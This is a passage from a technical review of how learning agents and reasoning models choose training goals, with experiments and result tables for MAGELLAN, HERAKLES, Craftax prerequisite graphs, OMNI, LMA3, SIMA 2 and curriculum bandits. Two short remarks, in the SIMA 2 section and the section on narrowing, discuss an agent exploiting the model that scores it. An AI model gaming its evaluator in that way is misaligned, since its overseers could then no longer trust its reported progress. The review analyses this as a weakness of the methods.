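A hundred attempts may not be enough, because if the agent's competence on carnivore goals is 1% when it first becomes able to grow herbivores, there is a 37% chance that all of them fail. MAGELLAN's agent still learned to grow carnivores, probably because its predictions generalised from herbivores. But the expert groups had better records and far more exploration of rare goals, and the experiment doesn't separate these advantages. A further experiment could do so by clustering the goals by the predictor's representation and spreading the uniform draws over the clusters, much as GRIMGEP did with images. This would need no expert and might close a good part of the gap.

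The result also depends on the success criterion, which requires 90% in every category. Of the 5,000 achievable goals, 4,800 are grasping or plant goals, so an agent that mastered those but never grew an animal would succeed on 96% of achievable goals and still miss the criterion. Requiring success in every category is reasonable for research on open-ended learning, where the hardest skills are the interesting ones. But the samplers probably differ much less in average competence over the whole goal space than this result suggests.

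All the non-uniform samplers in the experiments use ALP, so the experiments show little about whether ALP is the right score. The predictor already gives a success probability $p$ for each goal, and a sampler could use it to compute the learnability score $p(1-p)$. This would take half as many passes through the language model and require no stored copies of old weights. The main weakness of $p(1-p)$ is that it can stay high for goals decided by chance, which the agent can't get better at. Little-Zoo seems to have no such goals, since what the agent needs is either in the scene or not, so a sampler with MAGELLAN's predictor and the simpler score might do just as well there. The training experiment is good evidence for sharing results between goals through a language model, but much weaker evidence for measuring progress by comparing old and new weights.

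### Goals the agent never practised

The third experiment tested the predictor on goals held out from training. This is the most direct test of generalisation, since no attempt at these goals ever entered the buffer. The mean errors in predicted competence were:

| Method | Mean error on unseen goals |
|---|---|
| Expert groups | 0.09 |
| MAGELLAN | 0.11 |
| Per-goal records | 0.53 |

A per-goal record has no data on a goal the agent has never attempted, so its error there mainly reflects the method's default estimate. If the agent's true competence is close to 0 or 1 on every goal, always guessing 0.5 gives an error of about 0.5, and per-goal records did no better than that. MAGELLAN's error was within 0.02 of the error with expert groups, which only requires looking up the category of each new goal.

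The predictor's error was highest on carnivore goals, at 0.30. If the mean error gives each category equal weight, the other categories must average about 0.05 or 0.06, so the predictor was very accurate on most kinds of goal but rather poor on the rarest. This fits with its representation at the end of training, which still placed a few carnivore goals among the impossible ones.

How much an error of 0.30 harms goal sampling depends on how the error is distributed across goals. Suppose the agent has mastered the carnivore goals and the predictor gives all of them 0.7 instead of 1. The oldest stored weights predicted about zero, so the estimated ALP is about 0.7, and the sampler still chooses these goals much more often while the agent is learning them. If the predictor is instead right about 70% of the goals and gives the rest zero, the average error is the same, but the estimated ALP for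 the rest is about zero, so the agent hardly practices them beyond the uniform draws. The misplaced carnivore goals suggest that at least some of the error is of this more harmful kind.

### Replacing every goal

An agent that invents its own goals will keep encountering new ones. To imitate this, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the training goals partway through training. Little-Zoo has 20 million combinations, so there were plenty of new goals to draw from.

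When the goals are replaced, per-goal records become useless and have to start again from nothing. Retesting goal by goal takes a full round of tests, at least 25,000 episodes, to get one result for each new goal. Records for expert-defined groups remain useful if the expert can sort the new goals into the old groups. MAGELLAN can estimate ALP for the new goals from their text alone, and Gaven and colleagues found that it adapted to them through this kind of generalisation.

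There is less evidence here than for the main training run, because all the replacement tests branch from a single seed's run and share its training history up to the point where they branch. If that run produced an unusually good predictor, every test would benefit from it. Agreement between the tests indicates how noisy training is after the replacement, but not how much the result would vary between agents trained from scratch.

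The new goals also come from the same world as the old ones, with the same rules, so an agent that has learned that lions need cows can apply this to a new scene with a lion in it. A language model that writes goals for an agent, as in some of the systems mentioned earlier, might produce kinds of goal that the predictor was never trained on. The predictor would then have to extrapolate, and its error on carnivores shows that it can be inaccurate even on a kind of goal that was only rare.

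### Sharing weights with the policy

Gaven and colleagues also compared four architectures that differ in how the competence predictor connects to the language model and what it shares with the policy. Agents whose predictor had its own adapters learned more kinds of goal than agents whose predictor shared adapters with the policy.

The comparison measures the whole agent, so its result has two possible explanations. Shared adapters let policy updates disturb the predictions, as the previous section described, but they also let the predictor's training disturb the policy, which could damage the agent's skills even if the sampler chose perfectly. An experiment could separate the two effects by having an agent with shared adapters practise goals that another agent's sampler picked. Both explanations favour separate adapters, which use little extra memory, though the prediction then needs its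 own pass through the model.

### What a run costs

A run takes about 80 GPU hours per seed, or 640 hours for eight seeds of one method. Each run has 500,000 episodes, so an episode takes a little over half a second. This is little compute next to the large Minecraft curriculum, but quite a lot for such a small language model in an environment made of short sentences.

MAGELLAN uses extra computation to reduce the number of episodes it needs. The amount can be estimated roughly by assuming that an average episode lasts ten steps and the policy updates once every 64 steps. A run then contains about 78,000 policy updates and 2,400 predictor updates. At 50,000 passes through the language model per predictor update, scoring the goals would take about 120 million passes. The agent takes only 5 million steps, though each step needs several computations because the agent scores every available action.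 Goal scoring could therefore be a large part of the total computation. It would grow in proportion to the number of goals, reaching nearly half a billion passes at 100,000 goals.

A program can reduce this computation by storing each goal's old predictions instead of recomputing them, or by scoring only a random sample of goals. Whether MAGELLAN's trade-off is worthwhile then depends on how much compute each episode takes. In fast simulators like those of Rutherford and colleagues, testing the agent directly may well take less compute.

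Gaven and colleagues warn against generalising their findings to open-ended learning in the real world, since they used small language models and controlled test environments. A larger model should help the predictor generalise because it has a richer representation of what goals mean. But running it over an entire goal space takes more compute, and the earlier results on probes suggest that success becomes harder to predict from the prompt alone when a model reasons at length before acting.

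### A second environment: HERAKLES

The closest thing to a follow-up is HERAKLES, an agent that much the same group released in 2025 and revised in 2026. It was tested in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, on 17 goals that range from walking up to a tree to collecting a diamond. One policy, a language model with 7 billion parameters, picks a subgoal such as "collect wood", and the other, a small network with about 2 million parameters, carries it out. When the two policies reach a new goal together, the small network trains on those episodes until it can reach the goal alone. The language model can then use that goal as a single step towards harder ones.

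For this to work, the language model needs a list of subgoals that the small network can currently handle. HERAKLES builds this list with a predictor of MAGELLAN's design. At each decision, it includes each subgoal with a probability equal to the subgoal's predicted chance of success. If the predictor gives "place table" 0.7, the language model can choose it about 70% of the time. A minimum probability of at most 0.1 lets the language model sometimes try subgoals that the predictor underrates. This new use of the predictor is more demanding than choosing goals to practise, because the list depends on the level of competence, whereas goal sampling needs only the change in competence.

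Besides passing the predictor's filter, a subgoal must have succeeded in more than 10% of its recent stored episodes, and the small network must have trained on it a minimum number of times. Both checks use ordinary counts for each goal, which are easy to keep for 17 goals.

A second predictor, for the two policies working together, serves as the goal sampler. Its designers had to adapt it to Crafter, where the agent pursues several goals in a row without a reset. The sampler therefore estimates progress on each goal from the current situation only, since a table, for example, is much easier to place if the agent already has wood. Each attempt also adds up to six entries to the buffer, one for each of the first situations the agent meets, so that the predictor learns from more varied scenes. The designers kept only three old copies of the weights instead of 100. In a run of 250,000 steps,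 a window of 100 updates would probably have covered too much of the training to be useful. This change suggests that the window length needs tuning for each environment.

HERAKLES did better than three other agents over five seeds. The Crafter score combines the success rates $s_i$ (in percent) on the 17 goals as

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{17}\sum_{i=1}^{17}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1,$$

which gives a lot of weight to goals that the agent rarely achieves. An agent that always achieves eight of the 17 goals and never the others scores only 7.8.

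| Agent | Crafter score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| HERAKLES | 39.1 | 800 |
| BOSS (chains skills with a language model) | 27.6 | 400 |
| POAD (language model alone, basic actions only) | 23.6 | 240 |
| FuN (subgoals as learned vectors) | 7.8 | 20, on an older GPU |

The other agents learned faster at first but stalled once they had mastered the easy goals. HERAKLES also did better on longer versions of a goal. It collected four pieces of wood in 91% of attempts, almost as often as it collected one, while POAD's success rate fell from 80% for one piece to 7% for four. However, POAD made a wooden pickaxe in 75% of attempts, compared with 47% for HERAKLES.

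All four agents used MAGELLAN to choose their goals, so these results don't test it as a sampler. The differences between the agents come from how they pursue a goal. HERAKLES shows that the sampler can run in a second environment with a larger language model, but a comparison in Crafter with uniform sampling or simple running records would have been more informative. Running records would be a strong alternative with only 17 goals, because filling a window of 100 attempts for each would take 1,700 attempts. However, they would ignore differences between situations that the predictor can take into account.

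No other group seems to have replicated MAGELLAN or compared it with other methods so far. An obvious opportunity for a comparison was the 2026 study by Pappalardo and colleagues, which used 256 written goals in Craftax, a faster relative of Crafter. Its baselines did not include MAGELLAN, only uniform sampling, ALP, intermediate difficulty and training directly on the target task.

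## Using a language model's judgement of which goals are useful

Every sampler described so far scores a goal by how well the agent does on it or how fast it is improving. Neither score reflects whether the goal is worth learning or what the agent could learn next after mastering it. In a survival game, an agent may improve equally fast at collecting saplings and making a pickaxe. Both goals then get the same learning-progress score, although the pickaxe makes mining possible, along with everything that depends on it. Anyone who knows the game would treat the two goals differently, and a language model might too, since it was trained on much of what people have written about such games.

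### When the fastest-improving goal is the right choice

In October 2026, Pappalardo and colleagues worked out when a sampler can safely ignore these questions. Their objective is competence at the end of training, with each goal $g$ weighted by $w_g$. The total gain is the sum of the gains in each round, so it seems sensible to practise whichever goal would improve most in the next round. Three conditions together guarantee that this greedy choice is optimal.

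Learning progress alone is a reliable guide to which goal to practise only if all goals matter equally. Suppose one more round of practice would raise the success rate by 0.10 on collecting saplings and by 0.06 on placing a furnace. If the two goals count the same, collecting saplings is the better one to practise. If the designer cares three times as much about the furnace, a round of practice on it is worth 0.18, compared with 0.10 for saplings. A designer who knows the weights can easily correct for this by having the sampler multiply progress by them.

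Sampling goals by their own learning progress also assumes that practice on one goal leaves competence on the others unchanged. Suppose a round of fighting zombies raises the success rate against zombies by 0.05 and, because the moves are similar, raises it by 0.04 each against skeletons and orcs. The total gain is 0.13, more than from a round on saplings, but a sampler that uses only each goal's own progress would still pick saplings. It would also miss any harm that practice on one goal does to the others.

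Finally, a greedy sampler is only sure to find the best plan if practice doesn't change how much the agent can learn later. Suppose two rounds are left. The agent could spend both on saplings and gain 0.20. If it instead spends the first on placing a crafting table, it gains only 0.02, but it then knows how to set up a table, so spending the second on making a wooden pickaxe gains 0.30. The second plan gains 0.32 in total, but a greedy sampler never chooses it because saplings gain more in the first round.

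No real learner strictly meets this last condition, because an hour spent on a topic nearly always changes how much the learner gains from the next hour on it. But the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because greedy choice was also optimal for the strategic student when topics were independent and had diminishing returns.

Without any of the conditions, the value of practising $g$ for one round is

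$$\text{value}(g) = w_g\,\Delta_g(g) + \sum_{g' \neq g} w_{g'}\,\Delta_g(g') + F(g),$$

where $\Delta_g(g')$ is the expected change in competence on $g'$ after a round on $g$, and $F(g)$ is the weighted progress that the agent can still make in all later rounds if it practises $g$ now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. A learning-progress sampler estimates only the first term, and only from past progress, with the weaknesses described earlier.

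One could measure the other terms by testing how practice on each goal affects the others. With 256 goals, this means testing 65,280 ordered pairs, and the results change as the agent learns. Pappalardo and colleagues instead get a rough estimate from a language model.

### Two graphs drawn before training

Before the first episode, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, receives the list of goals, several pages on the rules of Craftax, and a description of the agent and its training. For every ordered pair of goals, it judges whether progress on one would help the agent with the other, either immediately or by making later practice more productive. Its instructions include a warning that a prerequisite in the game is not automatically useful to practise. For example, making a pickaxe requires wood, but the wood an agent has collected disappears at the end of the episode, and only what the policy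 has learned carries over.

The researchers repeat the exercise five times with the goals in a different order. The weight $C(s,t)$ of the link from goal $s$ to goal $t$ is the share of the five rounds in which the model included it. The downstream potential of a goal $g$ then adds up what it could unlock:

$$D(g) = \sum_{t \neq g} w_t \max_{\text{paths } g \to t} \left[\kappa^{\text{length}} \prod_{\text{links}} C\right].$$

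Paths have at most two links, and each link multiplies a path's contribution by its weight and by $\kappa = 0.3$. For example, suppose the only goal that matters is holding 64 pieces of wood. If the model always links "32 wood" to this goal, the link has weight 1 and "32 wood" has a potential of 0.3. Suppose "8 wood" has a direct link of weight 0.2, which contributes $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, and a path through "32 wood" with weights 0.8 and 1, which contributes $0.3^2 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 0.072$. Only the stronger path counts, so the potential of "8 wood" is 0.072. Links to a goal are removed once the agent achieves it 90% of the time.

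The sampler combines this with measured progress:

$$S(g) = \sqrt{|LP(g)|}\,\left(\tilde{w}_g + \tilde{D}(g)\right),$$

where the tildes mean that the program has rescaled the two quantities to make them comparable. The square root softens differences, so a goal that improves four times as fast gets only twice the score. A goal with great potential still scores zero if the agent's results on it are flat, which limits the damage from a wrong link.

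The second graph is for goals that the agent almost never achieves, where measured progress is no help. For each goal, the model either marks it as one a beginner could start on straight away or lists one to three other goals that the agent should be able to achieve first. The goal's readiness is the agent's average success rate on the listed goals. If the model lists only "32 wood" for "64 wood", and the agent achieves "32 wood" 60% of the time, the readiness of "64 wood" is 0.6. For goals at or below 5% success, readiness replaces progress in the score.

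The sampler allocates 80% of practice by the progress score and 10% by the readiness score, and spreads the last 10% uniformly. Building both graphs takes about 480 queries, a small number compared with the more than a billion steps of play. The graphs are then fixed, so a wrong link stays for the whole run, although the success rates used in the scores are updated as the agent learns. MAGELLAN's predictor instead learns which goals resemble each other from the agent's own results.

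### Tests in Craftax

The 256 goals range from holding one piece of wood to killing eight monsters on the deepest of the game's nine floors. Every episode takes place in a newly generated world. The agent is a network with about 6 million trainable weights, trained from scratch. It receives each goal as a fixed numerical encoding of the goal's text. Each experiment used five random seeds.

The first set of experiments measured success on one target goal, and the other 255 goals were only for practice. After 1.5 billion steps, the agent with both graphs reached the Dungeon (the first underground floor) in 44% of test episodes, held 64 wood in 17%, and placed a furnace in 79%. With absolute learning progress (ALP) alone, the figures were 2%, 0% and 0%. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both agents had about the same final success rate, but the agent with the graphs reached 50% success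 earlier in every seed. An agent that practised only the target goal failed on all four.

These gaps are large, but the weights put the ALP sampler at a disadvantage. ALP multiplies progress by weight, and every goal except the target had a weight of zero, so progress on helper goals did not affect sampling. The sampler chose goals uniformly until the agent began to improve on the target. Pappalardo and colleagues checked this by giving the target half of the weight and spreading the rest over the other goals. The ALP agent then learned to defeat skeletons faster, though still more slowly than the agent with the graphs. It got worse at reaching the Dungeon and still failed completely on wood and the furnace. This is fairly convincing evidence that general progress on a long list of goals isn't enough to reach a particular distant goal, and that the sampler needs some information about which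 progress leads there.

How good the idea has to be is less clear. When the researchers shuffled the goal names in the first graph, so that its links joined the wrong goals, the agent still kept some of the gain. In the successful runs on the Dungeon and the furnace, the shuffled graph happened to give a lot of potential to a real prerequisite, such as approaching the ladder or getting a wooden pickaxe. The remaining gain may be luck, but it could also mean that concentrating practice on a few improving goals helps even when the selection is poor.

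Most of the benefit came from the graph for downstream potential. Without it, no agent succeeded at wood or the furnace by the end of training. The readiness graph led to earlier learning on the Dungeon and the skeleton, but delayed learning on the furnace when added to the other graph, and didn't reliably improve final results.

The results also vary widely. The Dungeon average of 44% has a standard deviation of 27 points between seeds, and it fell to about 25% when the researchers made the weight on downstream potential three times larger or smaller. The choice of targets probably also inflates the winning methods' results slightly. The researchers ran each candidate target once with five of the methods, dropped two targets on which every method failed, and then counted these pilot runs among the five seeds.

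In the second set of experiments, all 256 goals counted equally, and training lasted 3 billion steps. With an agent limited to the game's basic actions, using the graphs gave a modest early lead that disappeared by the end of training. About 94% of the goals achieved by either agent were achieved by both.

The researchers then let the agent reuse its skills. While pursuing one goal, it could switch to its own behaviour for another goal for 32 steps, provided that it already achieved that other goal at least a third of the time. With this agent, the graphs raised the final average success rate from 25.5% to 31.3%, and the agent achieved about 106 goals at least occasionally, compared with about 81 for ALP. This result makes sense because the agent can call a skill by name, so learning a goal's prerequisites in the game is much more likely to help. When an agent has only basic actions, whether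 learning one skill helps with another depends on what happens inside the network, which is hard to predict.

ALP itself did better than uniform sampling with both agents, and better than a sampler that picks goals with success rates between 10% and 90%. This is evidence for choosing goals by learning progress rather than intermediate difficulty when the list of goals is long and varied. A possible reason is that chance limits success on some goals in Craftax's random worlds, as it did for jungle planks in Minecraft. But the researchers tuned their settings on ALP, in the same 256-goal task, and reused them for the other samplers, which gave ALP a small advantage. They also didn't test the learnability score $p(1-p)$.

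The method models only helpful effects between goals and ignores forgetting. It also relied on an unusually complete manual that covered recipes, monsters and the layout of every floor. A language model would have much less information about a world that nobody has described.

### Filtering out goals that people would find boring

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier method that adds a language model's judgement to a progress score. It addresses a different problem, that an agent could spend forever on goals that are learnable but pointless, such as rearranging the same cutlery in slightly new ways. Its sampler uses the progress estimator from the large Minecraft study, with a correction for goals that random actions often achieve. Given a list of the tasks the agent already does well, a language model labels the others as interesting or boring. The sampler multiplies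 the weight of each boring task by 0.001, which practically removes it.

The main test was in Crafter, with a list of 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent always failed. The boring tasks were to repeat something a set number of times, such as collecting five pieces of wood. GPT-3 labelled the tasks. The second test, in the grid world BabyAI, had 1,364 tasks, each a sequence of up to five instructions, and GPT-4 labelled them. The table gives the median number of tasks that the agent achieved at least 20% of the time, over ten runs of 100 million steps.

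| Sampler | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and interest filter | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The filter did almost as well as a hand-made one that was always right. It also worked when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones, or the same task in other words ("gather wood" for "collect wood"). Surprisingly, the agent with the filter also learned more boring tasks, roughly 68 compared with 46, although it hardly practised them. An agent that can collect one piece of wood needs to learn little more to collect five, and one that can make a stone pickaxe can attempt a range of tasks that the others can't.

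Zhang and colleagues built the list so that the distractors were plainly dull, which suits a filter of this kind. The Craftax experiments suggest a harder case. The agent that learned to hold 64 wood did so by first practising smaller amounts, which are the kind of numbered repeats that OMNI labels as boring. Skipping these repeats does no harm when the target is ten or less, but practising them was how the agent reached 64. Whether a goal is boring depends on what the agent is trying to reach, and a general sense of what people find interesting doesn't include that.

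### Writing new goals from success rates

A fixed list of goals limits what the agent can learn, so other systems use the language model to write the goals. These systems differ in how much information the model receives about what the agent can do.

LMA3, the agent in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, acts in a simulated kitchen, in episodes of 25 actions. For the first 4,000 episodes, it practises goals drawn at random from those it has already reached. After that, ChatGPT sees only the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has reached, and chains two to four of them into a harder goal, such as frying a potato, roasting an apple and serving both on a chair. ChatGPT also describes what the agent achieved in each episode and decides whether it reached its goals.

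In 10,000 episodes, the agent collected about 9,000 differently worded goals. The researchers had written 69 other goals that the agent never saw, and an exact test of its stored action sequences showed that it had achieved 98% of them. It also achieved 98% without the goal-writing step, so that step did not improve this result. A goal counts as "mastered" once the agent has reached it a single time, because the kitchen is identical in every episode and the agent replays the actions that worked. The researchers leave tracking success rates or learning progress to future work.

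Anyone who adds such tracking has to account for the judge's mistakes. On 100 episodes that people had also labelled, ChatGPT counted 9% of failures as successes and 9% of successes as failures. If those errors fell evenly on all goals, a true success rate $p$ would be measured as $0.09 + 0.82p$. An impossible goal would then have a learnability score of $0.09 \times 0.91 \approx 0.08$, a third of the maximum, and the agent would keep practising it. Learning progress would be distorted much less, because the constant 0.09 cancels and real progress only looks 18% smaller. In practice, the errors probably cluster on vaguely worded goals, which makes them harder to correct.

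In OMNI's version for unlimited goals, tested in a simulated 3D kitchen, GPT-4 received the tasks the agent did well and those it had failed so far, suggested new ones, and wrote code to check each of them. A progress sampler then chose from the growing list. After a million steps, the agent had learned 13 tasks to a success rate above 60%, compared with 2 for a progress sampler fed with random tasks and none for uniform sampling. The random tasks could require up to ten conditions in sequence, and each agent was given only the tasks its own method had produced. The result therefore shows mainly that GPT-4 writes more achievable tasks than a random generator.

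*Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*, a 2024 workshop paper by Pourcel, Carta and colleagues, describes a method that gives a language model estimates of how learnable and how difficult goals are. The method produced a higher share of learnable goals than an adapted version of *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), though the experiments were preliminary and the abstract gives no figures. In OMNI-EPIC, a successor to OMNI, a language model writes whole environments as code, compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones, and judges whether it is interesting.

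Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) applies the idea at a much larger scale. Its agent, built on a Gemini model, plays 3D video games from the picture on the screen, using a keyboard and mouse. In games it has never trained on, a second Gemini model sets tasks that should be achievable from the current situation, and a third scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The task setter also receives evaluation results, so it can steer practice towards weak skills.

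The main trial took place in ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village. The agent at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own attempts, it scored above 50 on all of them and averaged higher than experienced human players. With the task setter running, it learned to use the game's unfamiliar crafting menu, which it had failed to do before, and progressed far enough to build a shelter within an hour. In another trial, the agent practised in generated city scenes and also improved on most tasks in generated natural landscapes.

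The same model scored the fixed tasks and supplied the training reward, so part of the gain could come from the agent learning to do whatever that model scores highly. The shelter result is better evidence, since people gave the instructions and the game shows whether a shelter stands. But the SIMA Team didn't compare its task setter with one that receives no evaluation results, or with any ordinary sampler, so it's unclear how much the feedback contributed.

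That comparison exists for Craftax. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), a language model writes complete training levels as Python code that sets the terrain, the agent's starting equipment, the rules of combat and the goal. The program picks an existing level that the agent solves at least half the time and that either has no variations yet or has only variations that are still too hard (below 25% success). Among these it favours levels with a high $p(1-p)$. The model is given a description of that level and the agent's success rates on it and in the real game, and writes a variation. For instance, when the agent had become good at a level that supplied ready-made workstations, the model wrote a version without them. A fifth of all training takes place in the real game, and the rest on new and stored levels.

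At first, the agent ignored the goals of these levels and collected the game's easy rewards, so the language model couldn't distinguish a level that was too hard from one that the agent wasn't attempting. The researchers solved this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice what the agent typically earned in the real game.

After 2 billion steps, the agent scored 48.55 in unseen Craftax worlds, averaged over eight seeds. The best alternative scored 41.59. That was plain training with no curriculum at all, which beat or matched three methods that choose among random maps, including Sampling For Learnability. The agent with written levels made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and defeated gnome warriors in 15%, which no other agent managed. Versions of the system with parts removed, run with five seeds each, show where the gain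 came from:

| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Full system, model with 235 billion parameters | 48.55 |
| Starting levels picked at random | 46.44 |
| Model with 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| Model with 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Model chooses only the goal of each level | 42.82 |
| Plain training | 41.59 |
| Model receives no success rates and no starting level | 41.12 |

The language model's knowledge of the game didn't help without information about the agent. The version in the last row lacks both the success rates and the level to build on, so it doesn't show which of the two matters more. Choosing goals alone added only about one point out of seven, and most of the gain came from easier starting positions and rules. If the agent has to play for a thousand steps before it meets a gnome, choosing "defeat a gnome" as the goal helps much less than giving the agent a good sword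 and starting it next to a gnome.

### How a model's preferences can narrow what the agent learns

A language model that filters or writes goals also limits what the agent tries. In LMA3, once ChatGPT began to write goals from the list of mastered ones, nearly all of them were recipes with small changes in ingredients or style. The researchers attribute this to the kitchen environment, which offers little else to do. Still, the same agent discovered goals such as wasting food and hiding objects when ChatGPT described what it had done, and most of the variety came from descriptions of things it had done by accident.

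The examples in the prompt, written by an engineer, influenced what the agent learned more than the goal writer did. When the researchers replaced 11 simple examples of goal descriptions with 11 more abstract ones, the variety of goals rose and stayed higher. Adding the goal writer, which was meant to remove the agent's dependence on engineers, increased variety only slightly.

Counting goals is a poor way to detect narrowing, since 9,000 descriptions of a small kitchen must include a great many duplicates. The LMA3 researchers also sort the goals by their first verb and compute

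$$D^1 = \exp\left(-\sum_s p_s \ln p_s\right),$$

where $p_s$ is the share of goals that begin with verb $s$. This is the effective number of kinds of goal. If half the goals start with "cook" and half with "cut", it is 2. If 90% start with "cook", it drops to about 1.4, however many goals there are. It is a crude measure, because "grab" and "pick up" count as different kinds, but a falling value during training would be a useful warning.

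Zhang and colleagues expect the problem to get worse if anyone optimises against the model's judgement. A goal-writing model trained to produce tasks that the judge rates as interesting would eventually produce tasks that only look interesting. The paper suggests correcting the judge with regular human feedback. Asking the same model several times, as in the Craftax graphs, reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

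Whether a language model's misjudgement of a goal can be undone depends on how the sampler uses the judgement. In the Craftax method, a goal with no links still gets its ordinary progress score if it has any weight, and uniform sampling picks it about once every 40 rounds. In OMNI, a goal wrongly labelled as boring would need a thousand times the progress weight of an interesting one to get the same amount of practice. When a language model writes the goals, there is no complete list to sample uniformly from, so a kind of goal that the model never generates gets no deliberate practice. Such goals can enter the list through descriptions of what the agent did by accident, as in LMA3, or by keeping part of the training in the original environment, as Mitsides and colleagues do.

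## Choosing training problems for reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on maths, code or logic problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem and earns a reward of 1 for each correct one, and training makes solutions like the correct ones more likely. Each problem corresponds to a goal and each solution to an episode, and a sampler chooses which problems the model practises next.

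The model is autotelic at most in how its training problems are selected. People or generator programs supply the problems, a checker supplies the reward, and the sampler is usually a separate program that uses only the model's results.

The choice matters because of how the usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works. It compares several solutions to the same problem and gives solution $i$ the advantage

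$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar{r}$ and $\text{sd}(r)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Solutions with a positive advantage become more likely. If all the solutions are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, trace the use of the learnability score $p(1-p)$ for such problems to Foster and colleagues (2025).

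### A bandit over problem categories

*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats categories of problems, such as difficulty levels, as the options of a bandit:

1. Give every category $c$ a score $Q(c) = 0$.
2. For each place in the training batch, draw a category with probability proportional to $e^{Q(c)/\tau}$, then a random problem from it. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the scores count.
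3. Let the model write eight solutions to each problem, and update the model.
4. Set the payoff $r(c)$ of each sampled category to the average absolute advantage over all its solutions.
5. Update the scores of those categories by $Q(c) \leftarrow \alpha\, r(c) + (1-\alpha)\,Q(c)$, and return to step 2.

Computing the payoff takes no extra attempts, because GRPO already computes the advantages. For a problem with success rate $p$, the payoff averages $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the average surprise derived earlier, $2p(1-p)$, divided by the standard deviation. It peaks at 1 for a success rate of one half and is still 0.6 at 10% or 90%. A category in which the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a payoff of zero, although its overall success rate is 50%. The payoff measures difficulty, not progress, so it is highest for a yes/no question that the model answers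 by guessing.

Since the payoff can't exceed 1, a temperature of 1 keeps the sampler fairly close to uniform. With three categories, even one with a payoff of zero gets at least $1/(1+2e) \approx 16\%$ of the problems, and none gets more than 58%. In their main runs, which each covered one subject, Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for the smaller of their two models and temperatures between 0.2 and 1 for the larger, depending on the task.

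They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on three kinds of puzzle and on competition maths. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In Zebra puzzles, it works out who lives in which house, and in ARC-1D, it finds the rule that turns one row of digits into another. For each puzzle, they trained the models on the three easiest levels and tested them on those levels and a harder one. The baselines were random sampling and a fixed order from easy to hard. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions.

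| Test | 3B: random | Ordered | Bandit | 7B: random | Ordered | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, familiar | 85.9 | 55.1 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 82.0 | 87.2 |
| Countdown, harder | 47.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 55.5 |
| Zebra, familiar | 51.7 | 53.4 | 54.7 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 58.7 |
| Zebra, harder | 28.5 | 32.9 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| ARC-1D, familiar | 50.1 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 52.6 | 51.4 |
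| ARC-1D, harder | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 43.6 | 42.8 | 41.8 |
| MATH500 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 77.4 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| AMC 2022–23 | 34.5 | 35.2 | 35.1 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 17.5 |

On familiar puzzles the bandit gained at most three points over random sampling. On harder ones it gained six or seven points with the small model, but with the large model it gained only on Zebra. On AIME, a hard American maths contest, the small model's score rose by a third, but this was an increase from 18 to 24 correct solutions out of 240, with eight attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 contest. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint (saved version of the model), and the spread between repeated runs is not reported.

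In the maths comparison, random sampling followed the data set's uneven mix of difficulty levels, while the bandit started by giving every level the same share. Some of the bandit's gain may come simply from this different mix.

The bandit looks more useful when one model has to learn several subjects. Chen and colleagues trained the small model on all three puzzles together, with nine categories. On the harder tests, the bandit raised accuracy from 25.4% to 31.2% on Zebra and from 25.1% to 32.7% on ARC-1D. Countdown's best-checkpoint accuracy barely changed, but it collapsed midway through training with random sampling and stayed stable with the bandit.

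### A second model that picks the problems

Categories need somebody to define them. *ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a second language model, the curator, which has 0.6 billion parameters and assigns each problem a score. In each round, a fixed rule draws a set of candidate problems, and the sampler picks from them in proportion to the curator's scores. The model in training attempts the chosen problems and updates. The program then estimates how much the update helped on each one:

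$$\hat{u}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\,(r_i - \bar{r}),$$

where $y_i$ is solution $i$ to problem $x$ and the fraction is how much more likely the update made it. Suppose two of eight solutions were correct, and the update made each correct one 10% more likely and each wrong one about 3% less likely. The estimate is then 0.025, which matches a rise in the success rate from 25% to 27.5%.

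This is signed learning progress over a single update. It requires no new attempts because the updated model only has to process the solutions it has already written. Like earlier measures of progress, it assigns to each problem the improvement on that problem, even if training on another problem in the batch caused it.

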